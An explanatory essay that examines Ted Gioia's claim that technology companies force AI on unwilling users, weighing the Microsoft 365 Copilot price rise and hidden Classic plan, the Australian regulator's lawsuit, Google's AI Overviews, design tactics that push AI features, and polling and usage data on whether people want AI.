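# Ted Gioia's case that tech companies are forcing AI on unwilling users

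## What Gioia argues and how his essays were received

Ted Gioia, born in California in 1957, is an American jazz critic, pianist and music historian. He has written 12 books, including *The History of Jazz* and *Music: A Subversive History*, and helped found Stanford University's jazz studies program. He also has a Stanford MBA, advised large companies at the Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey, and worked for a time among Silicon Valley venture capital firms. He now writes The Honest Broker, a newsletter on the subscription platform Substack, where access to his paywalled articles costs $6 a month. In July 2025 he published an essay there titled "The Force-Feeding of AI on an Unwilling Public." He argued that few people will pay for AI, so technology companies build it into products people already depend on, charge them for it, and then count them as willing users.

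Bundling means selling two products together at one price, so that a buyer of one must take both. For example, Microsoft has added an AI assistant called Copilot to Microsoft 365, its subscription to Word, Excel, Outlook and the other Office programs. Copilot can draft a document in Word or an email in Outlook. A feature is opt-out when it is on unless the user refuses it, and opt-in when it is off until the user asks for it. Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results without users having to request them.

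Bundling also makes it harder to tell what people want. Once Word and Copilot are sold together at one price, a renewed subscription no longer shows which of the two the subscriber was paying for, and much of Gioia's argument depends on this.

### The July 2025 essay

The blogger Gene Veith discussed the essay for his readers in *Making Us Buy AI That We Don't Want* on Patheos. Gioia's argument has four premises and a conclusion.

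1. Only 8% of the public would pay for AI, according to a study that Gioia cites.
2. No major innovation that helped society has ever met so little demand. People wanted electricity, radio, telephones, refrigerators, television and the internet, and they paid for them.
3. People distrust AI or hate it, more so each month, so the companies selling it bundle it into their existing products and force people to use it that way.
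4. Bundling hides the losses on AI and lets the big platforms "pretend that users have totally embraced the new tech."

Conclusion: if companies gave people a choice, people "would reject this tyranny masquerading as innovation."

A company that sold AI separately, to the few people willing to pay for it, would earn little compared with its enormous investment, and anyone could see the loss. If the same company adds AI to a subscription that millions of people already hold and raises the price, it also collects money from subscribers who never use the AI, and it can count all of them as AI customers.

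Gioia's use of the 8% figure depends on his historical premise. John Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, makes a similar observation about the web in the 1990s and the smartphone in the 2000s. He writes that neither met a mainstream backlash and that regular people were "optimistically curious" about both. Electricity is a harder case for Gioia. In a comment on one of his earlier essays at The Honest Broker, a reader who heads the Mormon Transhumanist Association listed the alarms that greeted older inventions: electricity could kill a horse, photography would ruin painters, and people were not meant to fly so fast. Another reader called the comparison a false equivalence, arguing that modern computing is to those inventions as a hydrogen bomb is to a stick of dynamite.

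The 8% also describes AI a few years after it went on sale, whereas "everybody wanted" describes telephones and electric light after they had become common. It would be fairer to compare the 8% with the share of households that would have paid for a telephone when telephones were new.

Gioia supports the claim about choice with a list of AI uses he does not want and cannot refuse: customer service, responses to his Google searches, features in his software, emails, music on Spotify and books on Amazon. Only the software clearly fits the definition of bundling, because one price covers both the old product and the new one. Google charges nothing for a search, so an unwanted summary takes the reader's attention but no money. A business that puts a bot on its help line is cutting its own payroll. In each case someone else made the decision, so the complaint is about consent and would stand even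 if the AI were free and worked well.

Gioia's remedies are mostly legal. In *Am I Chicken Little?*, the blogger samchasler (2025) quotes him calling for transparency, opt-in, liability and intellectual property laws. If politicians will not pass them, Gioia wants voter initiatives or class-action suits. An opt-in law would do the most to address his complaint. Microsoft could still build Copilot into Word but would have to leave it off until somebody asked for it. Usage figures would then include only people who had chosen it, which would directly test his conclusion.

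### The booing in Austin and the backlash of 2026

Gioia had been making parts of this case for more than a year. In March 2024 he wrote about a promotional video on AI that drew boos at South by Southwest, the annual technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. A discussion on the community site MetaFilter, *“I actually think that AI fundamentally makes us more human.” (BOOOO)* (2024), reproduces his account. The booing began at the remark that "AI is a culture," grew when the audience heard "disrupted" used as praise, and was loudest at the line quoted in the discussion's title. Gioia concluded that the public had stopped admiring its tech titans and now feared them, and that the antipathy would "quickly escalate into hostility, maybe even rage."

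How much the episode proves depends on who was in the audience. In a commentary on the booing published by USC Annenberg, the University of Southern California's communication school, the commentator argued that no audience anywhere is more supportive of new technology. The festival crowd had cheered Twitter's debut in 2007, and the commentator would have expected boos at a labor convention or a Writers Guild meeting instead. But Quartz reported that the video, less than a minute long, ran before the premiere of *The Fall Guy*, a romantic comedy. That was a different crowd from the people who came to look for the next Twitter, and some of them may have had more in common with the Writers Guild. The clip was also unusually hectoring, with one speaker telling the audience to use AI and not "be run over by it."

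Gioia's readers mostly took his side, though not always for his reasons. One commenter at The Honest Broker thought the line "The users feel used" summed up the essay, and complained of devices and feeds that steer people away from what they set out to do. On MetaFilter, a participant who described himself as emotionally invested in the success of neural networks agreed with all nine of Gioia's reasons to be suspicious of tech leaders. He thought the crowd was booing the people in charge of AI, not the technology. Another participant raised a complaint closer to the later essay, saying that many services have dropped their paper and in-person versions, so customers must use an app to sign up or pay a bill, and that a company can do as it pleases when its customers have nowhere else to go.

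The phrase "force-fed" turns up in an essay from May 2025, The Honest Broker's *A Major Newspaper Publishes a Summer Reading List*. The *Chicago Sun-Times* had printed a list of recommended summer books, written with AI, in which the first ten titles did not exist. Gioia moved from this blunder to the charge that the owners of AI "have force-fed it upon an unwilling society," and he called for restraint from outside the industry, by legislation, litigation or public shaming. (A reader pointed out that the list came from a syndicated insert that other papers had bought as well, so the *Sun-Times* had not created it.)

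As evidence that users are unwilling, Gioia cited a KPMG survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries. He reported that more than two-thirds of respondents rated each of 14 risks from AI as moderate or high. This shows that people worry about AI, but it doesn't by itself show that they don't want it, since people also rate driving as risky and still buy cars. In the May essay, Gioia describes users' hostility to AI and how companies force it on them, but he explains little about how a company would profit from doing so. He filled that gap in July with his argument about bundling and hidden losses.

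By the end of 2025 Gioia had widened his subject from AI to technology in general. In December he suggested that the "tech backlash might just be the biggest issue of 2026." *In the New Toy Story Movie, Toys Lose Their Jobs to AI* (Gioia, 2026), published on February 23, 2026, repeated the forecast, which he said he saw confirmed everywhere. His lead example was *Toy Story 5*, in which a child's old toys fear extinction when she gets an AI-enabled tablet named Lilypad. He found it telling that the story came from Pixar, the studio that brought digital animation to cinemas in 1995. Studios choose plots they expect audiences to like, so the film is some evidence of the public mood, though it bears more on children and screens than on Copilot.

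Others were forecasting the same thing. Fortune's *Silicon Valley’s tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, also published in December 2025, quoted a partner at the venture capital firm 8VC who told colleagues that "the entire country is polarized against tech." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, had predicted that the backlash would be a major factor in the 2028 presidential election. By the time he wrote *The growing AI backlash*, he thought it might matter as early as the midterms.

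Tom Valovic, a writer on technology and society, replied at length to another Gioia essay, "25 Propositions about the New Romanticism," in which Gioia compares the present to the years around 1800, when poets and musicians turned against the rationalism of the early factory age. Valovic (2026) hopes the comparison is right but doubts it. He writes that Gioia may have found only a pocket of like-minded people, and that bills, banking and license renewals now tie everyone to the digital systems they would be rebelling against. This objection is awkward for Gioia because he insists that users have no way out, and the more trapped they are, the harder it is to see how a revolt would start.

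### Replies to the July essay

In his Patheos post on the essay, Veith calls the situation "a breakdown of supply and demand", in which companies are working around a lack of demand for AI. Conservatives often warn that governments can thwart a free economy. Veith adds that corporations can too, and that either can be tyrannical. He also says that nobody can opt out of Copilot or of paying for it, which is too strong, since Microsoft offered existing subscribers a Classic plan without Copilot at the old price.

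Samchasler agreed with nearly everything and objected to one point. He wrote that people can get rid of Microsoft Office because LibreOffice is free, opens the same files and has no AI. He thought search would be harder to escape because Microsoft's Bing also uses AI, and he asked why anyone unhappy with Facebook did not simply leave.

Commenters on the essay at The Honest Broker have the same disagreement, often with people who dislike AI as much as they do. A subscriber paying an extra $30 a year for Microsoft 365 asked Copilot how to remove it. Its long instructions began with Visual Studio Code, a program for software developers, and she concluded that she would have to download that program to remove Copilot. Another reader explained that each set of steps applied to a different application and that she could ignore the first. Other readers suggested ways to avoid AI, including typing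 "-ai" into a Google search, switching to DuckDuckGo, paying $10 a month for the search engine Kagi, and moving to Linux. One had bought a copy of Office 2024 outright for $30, and another was keeping a 1946 Remington typewriter in reserve.

A few readers rejected Gioia's framing altogether. One wrote, "I think people confuse being inconvenienced with tyranny." Another said he had once believed he needed to drink but had freed himself by insisting that he had a choice, and that the same was true of AI.

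Nearly all of these workarounds are for people who choose their own software. A university professor in the same comments could not use them, because her university buys the software bundles that supply her email and online meetings, and the AI came with them. She tells students that they may not use AI to research or write their essays, but the software the university gives them has AI built in, which confuses them and makes AI look legitimate. Other readers said much the same of offices, where everyone has to use the same programs. In these cases the institution chose the software, or at least signed the contract, and the people who use it had no part in the decision. Gioia's term "users" covers both groups, but his argument is much stronger for the professor than for someone with a laptop at home.

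The comments cannot show how common any of these views are, because the commenters chose both to subscribe to a critic's newsletter and to respond to his essay.

### Writers who reached similar views on their own

Complaints of this kind were in circulation before July 2025. OODA Loop's *Microsoft is forcing its AI assistant on people and making them pay* describes an Australian, Alistair Fleming, who uses Word to write scripts for a YouTube channel about 1990s Japanese wrestling. Each time he finished a line, Copilot's logo popped up and offered to help. In January 2025 Slashdot's *'Copilot' Price Hike for Microsoft 365 Called 'Total Disaster'* passed on the verdict of an editor at the technology site ZDNET that the price rise was a naked grab for cash. Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had already argued over the question *Why is AI so popular when nobody wants it?*

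Other writers also used Gioia's force-feeding metaphor. The newsletter post *Don't Push AI Down Our Throats*, by gpt3experiments, applies it to the spread of AI and blames billionaires' desire for money. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, wrote that the platforms were force-feeding AI to the mass consumer market, and received many replies from readers.

Hacker News users were divided when they discussed a different blogger's post, "Is there a no-AI audience?", in a July 2025 thread preserved on frontpage. Some wanted no AI at all. One said vendors were pushing it because they had invested tens of billions of dollars in it and wanted a return, which is close to Gioia's account of the motive. Another did not mind AI features so long as he could ignore them and keep a cheaper plan without them, and a third recalled that some iPhone owners had been disappointed when Apple delivered less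 AI than it had promised. Despite its title, Smashing Magazine's *No, People Don’t Want More AI In Their Life* (2026) also allows for AI features that take over the dull parts of a job and leave the rest alone.

The analyst Sara Watson told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that people object to AI appearing in all their devices and software upgrades when they never agreed to use it. Gioia makes a similar complaint, but he argues that companies force AI on people because people dislike it, while Watson's account treats the forcing as itself a source of the dislike. If she is right, an opt-in rule would reduce the hostility and some people might come to accept AI, whereas Gioia expects nearly everyone to leave it switched off.

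The economist Paul Krugman offers a third explanation in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, which traces the backlash to the companies' own marketing. They promised that AI would quickly transform the economy, partly to impress Wall Street and partly to scare businesses into adopting it, and realized too late that the public was listening too. Bundling plays no part in this explanation, so by his account the backlash could have happened without it.

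The sharpest challenge to the idea that the public is united in not wanting AI comes from Anil Dash, a technologist who shares most of the critics' objections to it. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, Dash grants that much of AI's spread is "due to default bundling" but adds that AI apps are at or near the top of the app stores almost every day because individual people choose to download them. Two months later, Dash (2025) wrote about the protests against AI in the Firefox browser. He said that people on Hacker News and the forums of Mozilla, Firefox's maker, take it for granted that "everyone" resists AI in their tools. Those people know a great deal about copyright and the abuses of big technology companies, but they are not typical of the billions who use the products.

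## Whether users were given a choice

Gioia says he has no choice about the AI in the products he uses, which could mean any of three things. The company may refuse to offer its product without AI on any terms. It may offer such a version but keep quiet about it, so that the choice is hidden. Or users may know of an alternative but have to give up money, time or useful features to get it. Much of what they give up is usually the switching cost, which is the money, time and trouble it takes to leave a product for a rival. An honest email from the company would fix a hidden choice, but it wouldn't help users who have no alternative.

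### The Microsoft 365 price rise

For most of 2024, Copilot in Word and Excel was opt-in for home users. Those who wanted it bought a separate subscription called Copilot Pro, and everyone else paid only for Office. Copilot Pro cost $20 a month, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft 365 Personal and Family now cost more*.

On October 31, 2024, Microsoft first built Copilot into its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans in Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand and raised their prices, citing customer feedback. Its announcement did not mention a plan without Copilot. On January 16, 2025, Microsoft (2025) did the same across most of the world, which gave most of its 84 million consumer subscribers access to Copilot. Existing subscribers paid the new price from their next renewal. In the US, the increase was $3 a month, or 43% on the Personal plan according to Tom's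 Hardware's *Microsoft 365 sees 43% price hike thanks to Copilot*.

| Annual price | Personal, before | Personal, after | Family, before | Family, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $69.99 | $99.99 | $99.99 | $129.99 |
| United Kingdom | £59.99 | £84.99 | £79.99 | £104.99 |
| Australia | A$109 | A$159 | A$139 | A$179 |

This was a good deal for light users who had been paying $20 a month for Copilot, since they could now get much the same thing for $3, up to a monthly limit. It was a poor deal for large households, which paid the higher price for a Family plan that covers up to six people but lets only the subscription owner use Copilot.

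Microsoft said the increase was not because of Copilot, a claim that Windows Central's *Your Microsoft 365 subscription cost is going up for the first time* reported with some skepticism. The company attributed the increase to the many benefits it had added over 12 years, including its Defender security software and the video editor Clipchamp. But subscribers who gave up Copilot and Designer, an AI image tool that arrived the same day, could return to the old price and keep both Defender and Clipchamp, so the extra $30 a year seems to have been for the AI.

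### Finding the Classic plan

Subscribers could get the old price back through the Classic plan, which Microsoft mentioned near the end of its January announcement. The plan had the same programs and cloud storage as before, and Microsoft promised to maintain it but not to add every new feature. The company offered it "for a limited time" and only to existing subscribers with recurring billing switched on.

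According to Microsoft's support page, subscribers who wanted to keep Word at the old price had to sign in, open their subscription, choose "Manage" and then choose "Cancel subscription" before they were offered the Classic plan. Those who had subscribed through Apple's or Google's app store might not get the offer. In Britain, according to Turner's guide for the consumer group Which?, *Microsoft 365 prices have risen by up to £30 a year*, the subscription had to be annual, and anyone who canceled the Classic plan could not return to it.

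Microsoft also added a setting that turns Copilot off inside each program. Word had it first, and the company planned to bring it to Excel and PowerPoint about a month after the launch. The setting helps people who find the assistant annoying, but turning Copilot off does not lower the price.

Veith's statement that nobody can opt out is much closer to true for new customers than for existing ones. Microsoft does not sell the Classic plan to new customers, so anyone among them who wants a full Office subscription has to buy Copilot with it. New customers can instead buy Office 2024 outright, but it covers only one computer and doesn't include cloud storage or upgrades.

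Even existing subscribers who knew about the Classic plan could not always get it. In *Opting Out of Microsoft 365's Copilot AI*, the software blogger Michael Tsai (2025) reports that he followed the published steps in January 2025 and saw only more expensive plans. After more than an hour of online chat, a support agent told him he could not switch until his renewal date. One of his readers found the Classic plan only after she accepted a different offer and then canceled its recurring billing. Another reader, who had "no clue" about the change, switched without trouble and thanked him.

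The offer has since become harder to find. In January 2026 a British subscriber complained on Microsoft's forum, in a thread titled *Request for 365 personal classic*, that he had been charged £84.99 instead of £59.99. A volunteer adviser replied that Microsoft had discontinued the Personal Classic plan. By April, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Classic Explained*, Microsoft was describing Classic as a limited option for some existing Family subscribers, usually shown while they were canceling. Tsai tried again when his subscription was due for renewal in November 2026. He canceled twice and never saw the Classic plan, but Microsoft offered him two free months of the AI plan he was trying to leave. People who moved to Classic early may still have it, but others can no longer count on getting it.

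### The Australian case and the investigations in Europe

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court in October 2025, alleging that they misled about 2.7 million subscribers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, the case rests on the October 2024 announcement and two emails. A subscriber whose plan renewed on April 19, 2025, for example, got an email in January announcing the AI features and a price rise from A$109 to A$159. A second email, about a week before renewal, warned that Microsoft would charge the new price unless the subscriber canceled. Neither email mentioned the Classic plan. The ACCC itself relied on consumers' reports to discover the plan, which appeared after subscribers clicked the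 cancel button.

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung break the allegation into three false messages: that subscribers had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more, and that their only other option was to cancel. The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft deliberately left out the Classic plan to keep more people on the more expensive one. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit Microsoft gained. If the court cannot work out the benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

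Ten days after the regulator filed its case, Microsoft (2025) apologized. It conceded that it could have explained the plan without AI more clearly to all subscribers, "not just to those who opted to cancel." It emailed them both options and promised to refund the price difference to anyone who switched to Classic by the end of the year. People who did nothing stayed on the Copilot plan and got no refund. At least one customer, Bruce D (2025), reported trouble accepting the offer in a post on Microsoft's forum, *I received an e-mail offering 365 Family Classic option but cannot switch*.

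Microsoft has been less apologetic in court. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an Australian law firm's analysis of the defence, reports that the company admits the announcement and the emails did not mention Classic. Microsoft argues that it did not have to mention the plan, because people who subscribe to software expect it to keep changing and Copilot was one more change. It calls Classic a "retention offer," a deal for customers who are already leaving, and says it always meant to discontinue the plan. It adds that both emails explained how to manage or cancel a subscription, and that its January 2025 announcement did describe the Classic plan.

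The Classic plan gave subscribers what they already had, at the price they were already paying. A retention offer is a better deal than the customer had before, such as the discount a phone company gives to customers who threaten to leave. Companies make such offers without advertising them, and nobody expects them to tell every customer. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with the argument, because the emails set out subscribers' choices but left out the cheapest way of keeping what they had. The court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis in July 2026.

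Two European regulators have since examined the same conduct. In June 2026, Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2026), objected that Microsoft appeared to have moved consumers to a more expensive plan by default, and said this might be an aggressive practice that restricted their freedom of choice. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on July 27 into whether customers were shown the plans and the price difference before they renewed. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), says that it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, calls the £25 gap between the two plans the central issue.

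Microsoft has admitted that its Australian subscribers had a choice and that its emails to them did not mention it. These are the facts that matter most for Gioia's claim. The American case is milder because the blog post announcing the change there named the Classic plan, although few people read a software company's blog before they renew.

### AI Overviews in Google Search

Google's summaries also began as an opt-in experiment in May 2023. A year later, Google turned them on for everyone in the United States under the name AI Overviews, and then extended them to much of the world. It did not include a setting to turn them off.

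Google's justification is that AI Overviews are a core feature of Search, like the panels of facts beside the results for a famous person or a city. It says that its systems show the summaries only when they would be useful, and that people who see them search more and are happier with what they find. The comparison with other features is partly fair, since nobody opted in to Google's spelling corrections, and a search page with a switch for every component would be a nuisance. But Google had run these summaries as an opt-in feature for a year, so it already knew how to let people choose.

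The workarounds all take some extra effort. When Google launched AI Overviews, it also introduced a "Web" filter, which shows a plain list of links. The filter is the closest thing to an official way out, but users have to select it again for each search unless they know how to change their browser's settings. One of Gioia's readers recommended typing "-ai" after a query. The minus sign is meant to exclude pages containing a word, but users have found that adding "-ai" tends to remove the summary too. It can also exclude good results that mention AI, which makes it useless to somebody researching the subject.

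Changing search engines is the more thorough solution. In most ways, search is easier to escape than Office, though Samchasler thought it would be harder. A person who moves to DuckDuckGo leaves no documents behind and does not have to convert files or persuade colleagues to switch. Changing the default takes a minute, as does changing it back. Google offers no general choice, but leaving it is easy. People who prefer Google's results will have to accept worse ones.

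### How software steers people toward AI

Between September and the end of 2024, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet collected examples of AI features added to software that used to work without them. Their paper, *Imposing AI* (2025), draws on 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 programs and apps, including products from Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. Some came from the researchers' own work, and others from friends, colleagues, social media and open calls on Mastodon, a social network. The researchers grouped the examples by tactic, then labeled every example and compared the results with an existing catalog of "deceptive patterns," design tricks that lead people to do things they did not mean to do.

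One set of tactics puts AI where users will see it. In the note-taking program Notion, AI features took up nearly a third of a toolbar and had colored or animated icons among plain black ones. Adobe Photoshop showed users a pop-up about generative AI, and when they closed it, a second message suggested the same feature. Snapchat pinned its assistant above conversations with friends, and users could not remove it.

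Other designs made it easy to start the AI by accident or slowed people down when they worked without it. In Notion, pressing the space bar opened the assistant, while every other command needed a slash. The European search engine Qwant put a large box of AI answers above its results, so people had to scroll further to reach the links. This supports samchasler's argument, since someone who left Google for Qwant would have found the same thing there. When an app let users decline, the button was often labeled "maybe later" instead of "no."

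The researchers also found features with no off switch. The exercise-tracking app Strava began adding AI comments to users' activities and gave them no way to stop it. YouTube started dubbing videos automatically, and viewers could turn the dubbing off for one video at a time but apparently not permanently. These are the clearest cases of users having no choice, although Strava users can ignore the comments.

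A second set of tactics concerns how companies present the technology. They mark AI features with sparkles to suggest magic, and give their assistants names that suggest helpfulness, such as Copilot and Companion. The researchers argue that both associations lower people's guard and excuse mistakes, by implying that users should try different words when the AI fails.

The study found these tactics in a wide range of well-known products, but it cannot show how common they are. The researchers looked mainly at software they used themselves and asked other people to send in examples, and people are more likely to notice an intrusive feature than a discreet one, so they give no percentages. They didn't ask users about their reactions or companies about their intentions, and they allow that some designers may have wanted to make AI accessible to new people. They also concede that "deceptive" is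 not quite the right word, since people generally know when they are using AI. Their complaint, which is close to Gioia's, is that companies use their power over products people already rely on.

### What it costs to leave

The reader who told Gioia that people confuse inconvenience with tyranny had a point about most of these examples. Users can close a pop-up in a second, and no law stops them from installing LibreOffice, which is free.

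However, the freedom to leave protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a subscriber would pay up to $120 a year to keep Office instead of moving to LibreOffice, and nothing for Copilot. When Microsoft adds Copilot and raises the price from $69.99 to $99.99, she stays because Office is still worth more to her than the new price, and she pays an extra $30 a year for something she does not want. Microsoft loses only the subscribers who value Office at an amount between the two prices. One of them may be the commenter on Tsai's blog who wrote that he would never pay $100 a year for Office and would drop it if the $70 plan disappeared.

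How hard it is to leave depends on what a person does with the software. Somebody who writes letters in Word could probably switch in an afternoon. Another of Tsai's commenters insisted that serious spreadsheet users have no good substitute for Excel, and called LibreOffice "janky." A third replied that such people ought to be using the programming language Python anyway. That may be good advice, but learning to program is a lot of work to avoid a $30 increase. The ACCC also says that the Microsoft 365 package has limited substitutes and that many people would not cancel it lightly.

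Beignon and colleagues add that people stay with a program because their files are in its format or because the people they work with won't switch. They also doubt that switching to a program without AI solves the problem for long, because companies can add AI to online software overnight for every user. While the researchers were writing their paper, AI suggestions began to pop up in Overleaf, their online editor. They could dismiss the suggestions, but they wondered how long that would last and whether a rival editor would add them too.

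People whose employer chooses their software, like the university professor among Gioia's readers, cannot make this decision themselves. The Australian case would not help them, because it covers only plans for home use, and the Italian and British investigations are also about consumers.

In May 2026 Britain's regulator began a separate investigation into whether bundling, default settings and poor compatibility with rival products limit the choices of Microsoft's business customers (CMA 2026). In October it proposed to designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status" in business software, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The designation could allow the regulator to intervene in how Microsoft sells its products, but it would not mean that the company had done anything wrong. If the CMA made Microsoft offer its business software without AI, each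 employer or university would decide whether to buy it that way.

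## Whether people want AI

Gioia predicts that people would reject AI if companies gave them the choice. In the survey he cites, only 8% of Americans would pay extra for it. A growing share of the public expects AI to do more harm than good, and few of Microsoft's business customers buy Copilot when it is an optional extra. The best evidence against him is ChatGPT. About 1.2 billion people use it every week, and its maker, OpenAI, had no widely used product like Word or Google Search to build it into. The evidence on both sides is accurate, but it measures people's opinions of AI, their use of it and their willingness to pay for it, which are different things.

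### The survey behind the 8%

Gioia's figure appears to come from a survey by the technology site ZDNET and the research firm Aberdeen. The pollster YouGov questioned 2,354 American adults online between March 6 and 10, 2025, and weighted their answers to represent all adults. According to ZDNET's article, reposted as Jikguard's *Only 8% of Americans would pay extra for AI* (2025), 8% said they would pay extra for AI assistant features in the products they use, 71% said they would not, and about a fifth gave neither answer. The share willing to pay extra was higher in Generation Z, aged 18 to 28, but still only 16%.

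Gioia shortens this to 8% who would pay for AI, which changes the meaning. Somebody who already pays $20 a month for ChatGPT could say no because she doesn't want to pay again for AI in Word. The question closely matches what Microsoft did when it added Copilot and raised the price, so the survey is good evidence about whether people want bundled AI, but much weaker evidence about whether they want AI in general.

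Some of the other answers support Gioia's case. Of the respondents, 31% said they would stop using a product if they could not turn off its AI assistant, and another 38% said they might. Many of them would probably stay, since saying they would leave doesn't commit them to it. An assistant that manages tasks and schedules was the least popular feature; 64% said they would never use one.

But 52% said they would use AI at least occasionally to answer questions, and majorities saw value in each feature listed, from 52% for AI in online meetings to 58% for AI in photo editing. Since only 8% said they would pay extra for AI, at least half of respondents saw value in AI photo editing but did not say they would pay more for AI.

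eMarketer's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports that resistance to paying is growing, because only 45% had refused to pay for such features in an earlier YouGov poll. That poll asked about smartphones, though, and the later one asked about products in general, so the different wording could account for much of the rise.

### What people think of AI

Newer polls support Gioia's claim that public opinion of AI is worsening. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, so many of the new pessimists were probably undecided before.

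The same poll asked how much AI affects people's daily lives now, and the answers had hardly changed in a year. If people were turning against AI mainly because companies kept putting more of it in front of them, one might expect them to report a bigger effect. The result fits better with Krugman's explanation, that the companies frightened the public with their own predictions. It does not rule out Gioia's, since people can grow tired of something even if it affects them no more than before.

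Surveys by Gallup and Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement. They cooled most among young adults, who are also the heaviest users. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which half of adults under 30 used AI tools every week, compared with 28% of all adults.

A 2026 Pew Research Center poll also found that many people use chatbots without expecting AI to benefit society. Landymore reports in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* that 49% of adults said they used chatbots, but only 16% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on society. Even if all of those optimists used chatbots, about two-thirds of chatbot users would not be optimists. In an earlier Pew survey cited by Brookings, only 33% had ever used a chatbot.

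Polls about regulation are less useful for judging whether people want AI, because people can want strict rules for something and still use it, as they do with prescription drugs. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a report on a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, says that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated.

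*One third of consumers reject AI on their devices*, from Tom's Hardware, covers a survey that is closer to Gioia's subject because it asked about AI on people's own devices. In it, 35% of consumers had no interest in the technology. Their most common reason was that they did not need it, ahead of privacy (59% of this group) and cost (43%). The 35% is a large minority, but Gioia expects nearly everyone to refuse.

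### Who pays for it

In Verasight's *Eight in ten Americans who recently used AI spent nothing*, a survey from the summer of 2025, 83% of recent users reported spending no money on AI in the past 30 days, and only 4% reported spending $30 or more. Verasight told respondents to include add-ons to services they already paid for, but a Microsoft 365 subscriber who had not noticed that AI was why her bill went up would have answered zero.

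Few American households pay for AI, though estimates vary widely. CPTV's *A handful of American households pay for AI* gives 3% for personal use and says sign-ups are growing. Telecompetitor's *Though 15% of Households Pay for AI* reports a Parks Associates survey of 8,000 people in which 15% of households with internet access paid for some AI application. Some of the gap may come from what each counts as AI and whether it includes work use. More than half of Americans would drop AI tools they had to pay for, according to Adweek's *More Than Half of Americans Would Drop AI Tools* (2026).

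Microsoft's business customers come closer to the test Gioia has in mind, because they can keep Office without paying extra for the full version of Copilot. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, each a license for one employee, which is about 3% of the roughly 450 million Microsoft 365 business seats.

The share has probably risen since, but it is unclear by how much. In July, MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) said that Copilot "grew 20 million paid users last quarter." The share was about 4% of seats if 20 million was the new total, or at least 8% if Microsoft added that many in three months. The lower figure is more plausible, since the company had needed more than two years to sell the first 15 million. Some customers also pay by usage, and their number grew by more than 75% in the quarter that ended in September, according to Millward's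 *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026).

These are Gioia's best numbers, since they come from purchases rather than polls. But employers make the purchases, and a company may decide that Copilot is too expensive even if half its employees would like it, while another may buy it for people who never open it. Some employees may also prefer ChatGPT.

### The people who went looking for AI

ChatGPT's user count is better evidence of what individuals want than the counts for most other assistants, because most people who use ChatGPT had to visit its website or install its app. Google has put its Gemini assistant on Android phones, and Meta has put its own into WhatsApp and Instagram, so their counts include people who opened the assistant by accident as well as people who wanted one.

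ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and passed a billion in July, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, writes that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. Growth then sped up. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) says ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the two months before November, and that people now ask it about a fifth as many search-like questions as they ask Google. Research covered by the UCLA Anderson Review finds that people search the web less after they start using chatbots.

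In December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates that this is one in 12 weekly users, or about 8%. This happens to match Gioia's figure, but his is the share of Americans who said they would pay more for AI in other products, while OpenAI's is the share of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide who have a paid plan. A company can have one of the largest subscription businesses in consumer technology even if only a small percentage of its users pay.

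The total includes business plans, which employers buy. The 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February were all consumers (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*), so the number of individuals who pay may not have doubled. OpenAI has not published the split between consumer and business plans.

Dash had argued a year earlier that many people use AI voluntarily. In Dash (2025), *I know you don’t want them to want AI, but…*, he describes telling people at the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona that hundreds of millions use the major AI tools every day. They often replied that employers force people to use AI and that companies push it into every product. Dash agreed, as he had when he attributed much of AI's spread to bundling. But he insisted that hundreds of millions choose to visit these sites, often for things critics look down on, such as making pictures to send to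 friends.

Dash was answering a blogger who wrote that nobody wants AI in Firefox, and he does not mention Gioia. His argument counts against the claim that people dislike AI so much that companies have to force it on them. It counts less strongly against the complaint about Word, since a person can visit ChatGPT every day and still not want AI in her word processor.

Dash also recommends that Firefox add a single button to shut off all its AI features, although he thinks only "a tiny percentage" of people want one. The ZDNET survey suggests that he underestimates the demand, since nearly a third of respondents said they would abandon a product without such a switch. Gioia would also give users the button, but he and Dash disagree about how many would use it.

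### The forecast of August 2023

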